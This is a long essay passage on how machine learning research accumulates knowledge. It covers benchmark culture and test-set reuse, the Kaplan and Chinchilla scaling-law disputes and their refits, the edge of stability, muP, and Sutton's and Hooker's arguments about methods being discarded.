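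Donoho mentions an early example of how much shared data can do on its own. In 1959 Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs helped scan 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. He and a colleague used them to check Woody Bledsoe's method and reported that they couldn't reproduce Bledsoe's results. Bledsoe asked for the data and received it by post on punch cards. He trained his program on 40 of the writers, tested it on the other 10, and got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow at the Burroughs Corporation divided the same data in the same way and reduced the error to 41.7%. A group at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7%. A disagreement about whether a method worked had become a series of measured improvements, although this took years and probably involved fewer than twenty copies of the data.

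Donoho even believes that if neural networks had not taken off in 2012, the same practices and money would have carried some other method to similar success. Through contests, researchers using older techniques had already brought face, fingerprint and speech recognition from poor results to human level. If Donoho is right, the lasting part of machine learning is its way of working, not any particular technique. He presents this as his own opinion, and Koch and Peterson give a reason to doubt it. They say that other kinds of model could not make the same use of graphics chips and very large datasets, so neural networks had an advantage that good research habits alone would not have given a rival.

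The practices seem to work outside machine learning. Researchers who predict the shapes of proteins have run a contest called CASP since 1994. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a 2024 Nobel Prize after their models far outperformed earlier methods on CASP, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes that prize as the first for benchmark-driven research.

Donoho writes that competitions "don't, inevitably, produce lasting results or knowledge," because a winning method may be a set of random tweaks that came first by luck. Other researchers have to find out which parts of the method matter, and they need the code to do that. Koch and Peterson say that DARPA's speech contestants had to share their methods, but Donoho notes that some other DARPA contests let entrants keep theirs secret, and that some large internet companies now do the same. By his account,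 a public ranking of models whose makers reveal only the scores has the same defect as the Netflix competition.

A journal later published Donoho's article with sixteen discussions, and *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists them. Lorena Barba describes the path to frictionless reproducibility as "still under construction" in the title of hers.

### Why reusing a test set should have failed

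This arrangement depends on the scores being meaningful, but by the usual rules of statistics they shouldn't be. A test set gives a fair estimate of how well a model will do on new data only if nobody used the test set to design the model. Textbooks therefore tell researchers not to use it until the end, but machine learning researchers publish their test sets online.

The size of the problem follows from two formulas. Take a test set of n questions, drawn at random, and k models, all fixed before anyone has seen a score. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε:

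probability ≤ 2k · e^(−2nε²)

If the probability is 5% and n is 10,000, ε is about 1.4 percentage points for a single model. For 1,000 models it is about 2.3 points, so with 95% confidence all thousand scores are within about 2.3 points of their true values. A million models would raise ε only to 3 points. Testing many models on the same data therefore does little harm, as long as nobody looks at the results along the way.

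In practice, teams look at their test scores while they are still developing their models. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team changes its model because of an earlier score, the model depends on the test data and later scores are no longer guaranteed to be accurate. The team can then keep rising in the ranking while its model gets no better.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and 1,000 programs answer every question by tossing a coin. Most will score within a point of 50%. If we discard the programs that scored below 50% and combine the remaining 500 or so by taking their majority answer to each question, the combined program will score about 57%. Each remaining program did slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and voting adds up those small advantages. On new questions the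 combined program will score about 50%, because its answers are still random.

More elaborate strategies can cause larger errors. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give the known worst case for problems with two possible answers. If a researcher chooses each of k models in the light of earlier scores on the same n questions, the error can be of order √(k/n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 questions, that is √0.1, or about 30 points. This is only a rough scale because the formula leaves out a constant factor, and the coin-tossers gained 7 points. How fast the error grows matters more than the exact figure. To keep the error from rising in the worst case, the test set has to grow in proportion to the number of models, rather than with the logarithm of that number, which is enough when the models are fixed in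 advance.

Researchers have used CIFAR-10, the collection of small pictures from the batch normalization experiments, in more than 15,000 papers. Each paper may involve many trials, and the test set has 10,000 pictures. If researchers' practice matched the worst case, CIFAR-10 scores would have become meaningless long ago.

In practice, reusing the same test data has usually done little damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. Kaggle scores entries repeatedly on one hidden dataset during a competition, then decides the final ranking on another that it uses only once. Models overfitted to the first dataset should score worse on the second, but the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting. When other researchers collected new test photographs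 for ImageNet, scores fell, but the models mostly kept their ranking.

### Why it mostly worked

Part of the explanation is that popular benchmarks often have many more possible answers than the two assumed in the worst case above. Feldman and colleagues prove a limit that shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 30 points in the example fall to 10 when there are ten possible answers.

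Researchers also build their models from a small number of designs, rather than submitting a thousand that guess at random, as in the worst case. These models tend to get the same questions right, because some questions are easy and others hard. Testing a thousand similar models therefore reveals much less about the test set than testing a thousand unrelated ones would.

Competition also helps, because researchers who care only whether a model beat the previous best ignore most of the information in the other scores. A competition's organizers can enforce this by publishing a new score only when it beats the old record by a set margin. The possible error in the record then grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, as it does for models fixed in advance. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues developed another protection, which adds random noise to the reported results. Their *Generalization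 in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) is one of the founding papers on the subject.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) details the complaints that benchmarks encourage narrow research and gaming, and that their results often fail to transfer to the real world. Moritz Hardt, who works at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts these complaints but still thinks benchmarks worked. His explanation, which came after the fact, is that people expected the wrong thing from them. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a very similar one, but the ranking of models is much more stable. He therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of a benchmark.

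A researcher deciding which of two designs to build on mainly needs to know which is better, even if the ranking doesn't show why it is better or how well either will do in a hospital. If the ranking usually holds on other data, nobody has to run the comparison again, which is a simple form of cumulative progress. Hardt also thinks the field was lucky, since it adopted the method without a theory of when it would work.

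### Does the scoreboard narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson admire what benchmarks achieved, but they think the field became a monoculture as a result, concentrated on one very productive approach. They searched their 90,000 papers for terms belonging to five approaches to AI and estimated how fast new papers appeared on each. From 2013, that rate rose rapidly for deep learning but stayed flat for the other approaches. Their share of the field shrank because the field as a whole was growing exponentially.

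Their explanation starts with careers. If a paper needs a record score to get into a leading conference, the safest plan is to slightly improve the method that holds the current record. Larger networks reliably scored higher, and large companies could afford them. Other strengths came to count for less. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data, but tables of accuracy alone have mostly replaced those plots. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the same study, emphasizes that benchmarking and deep learning reinforced each other. Deep learning did well on benchmarks because it was accurate, and it was difficult to evaluate in other ways because nobody could see how it worked.

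Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, worry about ideas that become useful only later, often for purposes their inventors didn't foresee. Graphics chips, for example, were developed for video games before they were used for AI. A new approach also has to compete with rivals that have had years of tuning. Researchers published neural methods for translation in 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues also quote Ben Recht's answer to Donoho, which compares machine learning to a vast evolutionary search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores other goals. Recht and Rahimi had earlier accused machine learning of being alchemy, so Recht's agreement that the search is powerful carries some weight.

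It isn't clear that the narrowing was a mistake. Such a monoculture looks much like Kuhn's normal science, the kind of research that accumulates. Koch and Peterson themselves say that nobody can answer whether it produces knowledge better or worse than basic science does. They also think it may be bringing the field closer to its original dream of general AI.

The translation example is also weaker than it looks. Neural systems needed computers and data that did not exist in 1997, so some of the delay would have happened under any system of evaluation. When the neural systems were ready, benchmarks showed that they were better, as Lotfi and colleagues concede. All their examples are ideas that survived, so they can show that a benchmark may hold an idea back, but not how many ideas disappeared for good, and the argument depends heavily on that number.

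Their proposals are mild. They want to keep benchmarks and add other forms of evaluation, long-term funding, and venues for work that nobody can yet compare by score.

Campolo objects to the way benchmarks make researchers think about time. The "state of the art" is the best score today, and a new record replaces it without anyone having to explain the old one. When scores approach the maximum, as Lotfi and colleagues say they largely had on the leading benchmarks by mid-2026, researchers design a harder test and try to raise scores on that. Campolo calls this culture "presentist", meaning that researchers expect more of the same improvement but have no particular goal. He also thinks benchmarks quiet theoretical disputes without resolving them.

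Campolo offers these as hypotheses in a short commentary. The point about disputes is only partly right, because DARPA's contests of 1987 and 1988 settled which approach transcribed speech better.

The contests did not show why the statistical model was better, and researchers who care only about the next record have little reason to find out. Donoho's community review is supposed to provide that explanation, but researchers competing for the top score are not rewarded for the time it takes.

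### What a score supports

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, much like an intelligence test. Psychologists have long insisted that a test score means little without an argument connecting it to the trait being tested. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for such an argument in machine learning too. They write the requirement as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with further assumptions A.

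The most basic inference from a test score is that the model will do about as well on new data of the same kind. This holds if the test data are independent of the model, are sampled randomly from the same source as the new data, and are numerous enough. Work on reused test sets shows that the test data need not be fully independent of the model, but researchers may then need more of them.

ImageNet's standard contest has 1,000 categories, and 118 of them are breeds of dog. A higher score there shows progress in classifying images generally only if the gain carries over to other collections and the contest represents the general task reasonably well. People can gather evidence for both assumptions, but it has to come from outside the score itself.

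Low scores need the same care. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and every model did badly. Some took this as a sign that life outcomes are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this conclusion requires first ruling out other explanations, such as too few families in the data or important facts that nobody had recorded.

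Language models make it harder to infer even which model is better from test scores. They train on huge quantities of text from the web, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the test questions were in it. A weaker model may score higher because its training included more questions like those on the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before comparing them.

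Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a different problem, because adding new models can change the order of the existing ones. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average place on three tasks. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, and model B comes second on the first two and first on the third, so A leads. Then two weaker models join. Both lose to A and B on the first two tasks, but on the third they beat A and lose to B. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, and B's are still 2, 2 and 1, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. The stable rankings that made the older benchmarks useful are therefore harder to get from the newer ones.

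Finally, shared tests depend on someone knowing the right answers. As models overtake the people who grade them, developers increasingly use other models as judges, and these tend to favor their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a small set of human labels. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

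## The view that a predictive theory of deep learning is forming

Benchmarks rank models that have already been trained, so engineers who want to forecast how a model will turn out before training it need a theory, or at least a dependable formula. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is beginning to form and calls it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics called mechanics. The paper is partly a survey and partly a manifesto, and several of its fourteen authors did some of the work it describes.

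Physicists can relate the pressure of a gas to its temperature without tracking individual molecules. Simon and colleagues want a similar theory of neural network training. They look for laws about totals and averages, such as the loss, and care more about predicting typical behavior than about proving that some outcomes are impossible. They think the prospects are good because researchers write the training rule themselves and can record every weight at every step. The work is still difficult because billions of weights affect one another at once.

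Such a theory would mainly cover how networks learn. What a particular trained network computes could still be a Type 2 problem in Marr's sense, even if its training followed simple laws.

### Five lines of evidence

Mathematicians can work out exactly how some simplified networks learn. One example is the deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add, without the rule that replaces negative totals with zero. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, under certain conditions, such a network learns the stronger patterns in its data before the weaker ones. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

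Other results come from letting the number of neurons in each layer go to infinity, which often simplifies the equations. Theorists then check whether real networks behave similarly. Physicists derive the gas law in a similar way, by assuming infinitely many particles, and the law still works for the finite number in a balloon.

Researchers have also found simple formulas that hold across many experiments and worked out how some hyperparameters trade off against each other. For example, basic gradient descent follows nearly the same path if you double the learning rate and the batch size and halve the number of steps.

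Finally, very different networks often end up alike. In one experiment, image generators with different architectures turned the same random noise into nearly identical images. This suggests a common cause, which a theory could describe without covering the details of every design. But Simon and colleagues concede that nobody knows how widely this holds, and that how similar networks appear internally depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

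This evidence shows that parts of deep learning are regular enough to have a theory, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning", and that work with large models "remains more alchemy than science", more than eight years after Rahimi's speech. Their best cases are scaling laws, the edge of stability and a method called μP, and these achieve quite different things.

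### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters (another word for weights) to 1.5 billion. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). When a model had plenty of data and training time, so that only its size held it back, the loss followed a power law:

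L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. At a fixed number of parameters, varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss.

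A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND calculations, so doubling the model means halving the data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much data. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on 300 billion tokens.

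Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to about 16 billion parameters and reached a different answer. They described the loss with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text completely. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for having finite data. With a fixed budget, enlarging the model shrinks the second term and raises the third. Calculus puts the lowest loss where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and combining this with C = 6ND gives

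best N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, and model size and data should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula and got an exponent of 0.46. They got 0.50 and 0.49 with two other methods that estimate the best model size more directly from the training runs.

The formula implied that Gopher was four times too large for the compute used to train it. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. This was a real prediction, because Chinchilla was over four times larger than any model used to derive the formula.

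### What had gone wrong in 2020

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so they overestimated the loss that a shorter run could reach. The explanation was plausible, but Hoffmann and colleagues had not shown that the schedule changed the best split between model size and data.

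Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested it with over 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the setup piece by piece. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size fell as follows:

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
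| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size instead, with no lowering of the rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warmup was the same length for every model, so the small models needed extra data just to complete it. The small models also trained on such large batches that they took only a few hundred steps.

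The learning rate schedule barely mattered, since Porian and colleagues got Chinchilla's exponent without lowering the learning rate at all. As with batch normalization, Hoffmann and colleagues' result worked, but their explanation of Kaplan and colleagues' error didn't hold up.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) offers a simpler explanation. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter counts had left out the embeddings, which convert tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's formula, counted parameters as Kaplan had, applied it to Kaplan's range of model sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

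Both studies find that counting matters and the schedule doesn't, but they disagree about how much of the gap counting explains. In Porian's runs, changing the counting closed well under half of it. Part of the disagreement may come from the target figure, because Kaplan's published 0.73 includes a correction for batch size and was 0.88 without it. On either account, Kaplan and colleagues found a real pattern in small models and extrapolated it to sizes where it no longer held.

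### Later refits

Chinchilla's formula then needed a correction of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colors of dots in a published chart. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported did not fit these points well. Their confidence interval for one exponent ran only from 0.454 to 0.455, and an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged errors where it should have summed them, as a lead author of the original paper confirmed. Rounding in the published constants made the fit worse still. The new fit was

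L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

This formula shows why Chinchilla beat Gopher. Gopher's penalties come to 0.050 for size and 0.132 for data, which gives a loss of about 2.00. Chinchilla's are 0.081 and 0.075, for a loss of 1.97. The total fell only slightly because most of it is the 1.817 that no model can remove, but the part that developers can reduce fell by 14%.

The refit also resolved an inconsistency. The old constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, but Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20. The new constants give about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues had found a mistake in an influential paper, and correcting it supported the paper's main conclusion.

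Work from 2026 supports the equal split but raises doubts about the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) again finds nearly equal exponents, but it also finds that general-purpose curve-fitting methods predict losses more accurately than the formula. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula fits well within the range of the data, but when fitted to small runs, it predicts large ones less accurately as the gap in compute widens. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) reports that the formula still extrapolates the loss better than a plain power law. But different constants can fit the same runs about equally well, so advice on model size that depends on the constants is fragile.

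*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that researchers need to vary the ratio of tokens to parameters in their small training runs to get reliable forecasts. In another of Hoffmann's methods, probably the most widely used, researchers train models of several sizes with the same amount of compute, fit a parabola to their losses and take its lowest point. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that fitting a parabola introduces systematic errors.

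These studies test and repair a shared formula, which is a good sign of cumulative work. *Skaling* (2026) combines Kaplan's way of linking size and data with Chinchilla's exponents. On one large collection of runs, the combined formula's errors within the range of the data are about half of Chinchilla's.

Forecasts can also succeed across a very large gap in compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI fitted a curve to one family of models, which is easier than finding constants that hold in general.

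The target of these forecasts is also narrow. Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but that budget excludes the cost of running the model afterwards. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a smaller model is considerably cheaper to run, so a developer who expects heavy use may do better to train a smaller model on more than twenty tokens per parameter.

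Scaling laws summarize measurements and often predict new ones, but they do not explain why the loss follows a power law. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the geometry of the data, on how networks pack many features into few neurons, and on power laws in the tasks. Simon and colleagues concede that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic models.

*thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic blog post by a researcher in the area, explains why predicting the exponents correctly would be so convincing. An exponent is a single number that depends on the data, the architecture and the training method, so a theory that got it right would probably be right about all three. Researchers now have to measure the exponents again for each new setup, which is the kind of repeated work that a foundation is supposed to remove.

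### The edge of stability

The next result involves a limit that anyone can derive. Take a loss that depends on a single weight w:

loss = ½λw²

The curvature λ measures how quickly the slope changes. The slope at w is λw, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

new w = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

Each step multiplies the weight's distance from the bottom of the valley by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. Training converges only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so every step overshoots the bottom but halves the distance to it. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is more than 100 times its starting distance from the bottom.

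The curvature of a network's loss differs by direction, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. If the loss were exactly quadratic, training with learning rate η would diverge if the curvature in even one direction exceeded 2/η. This suggests choosing a learning rate that keeps the sharpness well below that limit.

Real networks reach this threshold during training. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, and his colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 at several learning rates, using the whole training set for every step. In each case the sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value, so halving the learning rate doubles the level at which the sharpness settles. Cohen and his colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

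Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why training doesn't diverge there. In a real network the curvature varies from place to place. In a simplified version, suppose the loss is ½λ(v)u², where u is the weight bouncing across the valley and the curvature λ depends on another weight v. The slope with respect to v is then ½λ′(v)u², where λ′ is the rate at which the curvature changes with v. Gradient descent therefore moves v toward lower curvature, and it does so faster when the bounces are larger. Once the curvature drops below 2/η, the bounces shrink, the sharpness begins to rise again, and the cycle repeats.

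This result is stronger than a scaling law in one respect, because the formula 2/η has no constants to fit. It predicts the plateau before the run starts, and Damian's account explains what holds the sharpness there. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues averaged out the bounces and treated training as a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature. For several optimizers, this closely predicted the path of the weights.

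The theory does not explain why the sharpness rises. Theorists have proved that it rises in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic networks. The cleanest results also assume that every training step uses all the data, whereas practitioners nearly always use small batches. Researchers developed the theory after observing the behavior it explains, although it has since made predictions of its own.

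### Tuning a small model to set up a large one

The result with the most obvious practical use concerns the learning rate. Engineers usually find a good learning rate by trying several, which is affordable for a small model but not for one that costs millions of dollars to train. The best learning rate for a small network is normally wrong for a wide one.

A neuron adds up contributions from the n neurons in the previous layer. The weights start out random, so the contributions partly cancel and the total grows only as √n. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes do not cancel. If an optimizer such as Adam changes each weight by 0.001, and each incoming number is about 1, the total can shift by 0.1 in a layer of 100 neurons and by 10 in a layer of 10,000. The engineer therefore has to reduce the learning rate in proportion to the width, or steps that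 suit the small network will be far too large for the wide one.

Greg Yang and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. They wrote each hyperparameter as a constant multiplied by some power of the width, and asked which powers would keep training from stalling or exploding as the width goes to infinity. With any workable choice, either the network's internal features stay almost fixed at their random starting values and the output improves through tiny changes to a huge number of weights, or the features adapt to the data. Useful networks generally need to learn features, so the researchers recommended the scaling that produces the second outcome, which Yang called the maximal update parameterization, or μP.

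If this is right, the best learning rate should stay about the same as a network gets wider. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tested transformers of different widths on WikiText-2, a standard text dataset. The best learning rate fell as width increased under the usual scaling but stayed nearly constant under μP, so engineers could tune a narrow model and reuse its settings on a wide one.

This is the best example so far of theory giving engineers a usable rule in advance. The explanation is incomplete because the mathematics describes infinitely wide networks, and real ones are much narrower. The settings carry over only because the best values stop changing at quite modest widths, and Simon and colleagues cite work that has begun to explain why.

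Researchers can also find such a rule by experiment. Porian and colleagues found the best learning rate and batch size for models of 5 to 108 million parameters by trial, fitted power laws to the results, and extended them to larger models. The predictions were good enough to recover Chinchilla's exponent. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Quick Paper Review*, similarly argues that people could have found μP by experiment or with a simple toy model. Its author had also heard from engineers that academic theory of this kind had not been useful for large language models.

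The same reviewer partly withdrew the criticism a few days later in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had thought of μP as the work of one brilliant person before reading the earlier papers. In 1994, Radford Neal studied random networks with one infinitely wide layer. Later researchers extended this to deep networks and then to their training, but in their version the features stayed fixed. Around 2018, several groups found a different way of taking the limit that let features change, but only in two-layer networks. Meanwhile, a team at Google was studying how signals pass through deep networks before training. Yang worked with members of that team and developed a framework that covered the earlier limits as special cases. The reviewer concluded that this tradition had "produced cumulative progress" and made predictions that experiments confirmed.

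Kuhn's warning about tidy histories applies here, since anyone who works backwards from a success will find a line of work leading up to it, but the links in this one are specific. Results in the Google papers are special cases of Yang's main theorem, and μP for deep networks extends the two-layer limit. Each group used what the previous one had proved, so this work passes Hamming's test better than most results in machine learning.

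### The sceptics' arguments

Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that capable people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. They reply that the successes worth explaining are recent, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that major sciences took decades to develop.

The history behind this objection is less damaging than it sounds. The essay *the paper that killed deep learning theory* describes what went wrong with the older research. Until about 2016, most theorists tried to prove that a network's error on new data would be close to its error on the training data. Their proofs needed a limit on how complicated a function the network could learn. Zhang and colleagues then trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels, and one network learned to give the assigned label for 95% of its ImageNet training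 pictures. If the same network and training method can memorize random labels, no general limit on what the network can learn will explain why it does well on new pictures when the labels are true.

That experiment refuted one approach, which learning mechanics doesn't depend on. But one could defend any unsuccessful program by replying that sciences take decades. The older theorists couldn't explain why trained networks do well on new data, and that question is still open. The reviewer who praised the work behind μP says that nothing in it answers the question. The essay's author also complains that learning mechanics avoids the old failure largely by attempting less.

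Another objection is that large language models are too complicated to understand from first principles. Simon and colleagues accept that a full account is far off and defend what they call local theories, which cover one part of the process and can be useful alone. This seems right, and μP shows that it can work, but it is a considerably smaller claim than the one in their title. *Quick Paper Review* argues that most of the theory so far explains what experimenters already knew, and that even a complete learning mechanics would not reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned. Still, a reliable theory of one part is worth having for building on earlier results, even if a full theory never arrives.

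Some sceptics think the field is missing a theory of data. A commenter on the review found the existing mathematics impressive but took its failure to connect with leading models as a sign that the important complexity lies in the data networks learn from. The reviewer answered that nobody has shown that a theory of data would be any more useful. Simon and colleagues think both kinds of theory are necessary. The commenter may well be right about the gap, since many researchers suspect that scaling exponents come mostly from the structure of the data, and *thoughts on learning mechanics* reports having found no satisfying theory of that structure yet.

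The last objection is that AI systems will work out how they learn before people do, so people have little reason to try. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. *Quick Paper Review* calls this their weakest reply, mainly because its author doubts that the theory is useful now. Simon and colleagues offer no evidence for their forecast about who will make the breakthroughs. Their point about oversight is better, because it holds whether people or AI systems find the theory. Anyone who raises the objection also accepts their main claim, since an AI system that worked out why networks learn as they do would have produced a scientific theory of deep learning. People would still have to understand that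 theory before they could build on it.

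## The view that each generation replaces the last one's work

A theory of how neural networks learn is useful only as long as people use neural networks, and AI researchers have changed their main method before. In the late 1960s they largely gave up on neural networks in favor of symbolic AI, in which a program works with facts and rules written by people. After 2012 they switched back to neural networks. The strongest case that AI discards its foundations rests on these two reversals and the work researchers left behind.

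### What researchers left behind

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Its builders learned how to get rules from experts, chain them and combine uncertain conclusions. But somebody had to write and maintain every rule, and the programs failed on cases that the rules didn't cover. Companies lost interest in the late 1980s, and programs that learn from data gradually took over. The main loss was the ability to explain a conclusion. When a doctor asked MYCIN why it had reached a conclusion, it could show the rules it had used, but a neural network has no such list of rules.

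Computer vision programs used to rely on features that people had designed. One of the best known, SIFT, describes a small patch of a photograph with 128 numbers that record how sharply the brightness changes and in which directions. It measures those directions relative to the patch's main direction, so the numbers stay about the same if someone rotates the photograph. Neural networks that learn their own features displaced this approach for recognizing objects. An ordinary image network has to learn SIFT's built-in tolerance of rotation from examples.

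Language programs used to work as a pipeline. One stage labeled each word as a noun, verb and so on, a parser then worked out the grammar of the sentence, and later stages used the result to translate it or answer a question. Linguists annotated large collections of sentences by hand to train and test each stage. Mistakes in an early stage spread to the later ones. Networks trained on the whole task at once then made most of the stages unnecessary, but developers could no longer check the output of each stage to see where a mistake had come from.

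In all three cases the field gained performance and lost some power to explain, much as Kuhn's chemists did when they gave up phlogiston.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known explanation for this pattern comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use more computation beat methods with built-in human knowledge by a large margin. Researchers usually plan a project as if their computers will stay the same, and adding their own knowledge is then one of the few ways to improve a program. This is satisfying and helps in the short run, but computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, a method that can use the extra computation will have 32 times as much after ten years, while the built-in knowledge does not grow. That knowledge also tends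 to complicate a program and make extra computation harder to use.

Sutton calls the effort to build human knowledge into AI systems "a colossal waste of researcher's time". His first example is chess. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning then beat the statistical models.

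Sutton's examples are less clear-cut than he suggests. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, scored positions by checking for about 8,000 patterns, many of which its builders had chosen and tuned with a grandmaster's help. Sutton also says that computer vision has discarded SIFT, but programs that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs kept using it long after 2012. Still, the overall direction is hard to dispute, and the hand-built part shrank over time in each of his cases.

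### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Training a network with several layers requires backpropagation, an efficient way of calculating how the loss changes with each weight by working backwards from the output. Hooker reports that researchers invented backpropagation in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988, a clear case of a field redoing its own work. Most of the other components were also available by 1989, but deep networks were not widely accepted for another two decades.

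Hooker blames much of the delay on the available computers. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which ordinary processors did poorly and graphics chips did well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two ordinary processors and four graphics chips. Programming languages also contributed to the delay. LISP and Prolog, which AI students were expected to master, suited the logical rules of expert systems but made neural networks awkward to write.

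The same thing may be happening to today's alternatives. Capsule networks, a design from 2017, were meant to fix weaknesses of image networks, such as their poor handling of rotation. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips the field has adopted. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern that chips optimized for transformers could hold back other language model designs, such as those that generate text by diffusion. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful and recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build them.

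Hooker concedes that nobody can easily check whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines. But her argument exposes a gap in Sutton's. Whether a method "scales with computation" depends partly on which computations chips run efficiently, and designers now choose those based on which methods are already popular.

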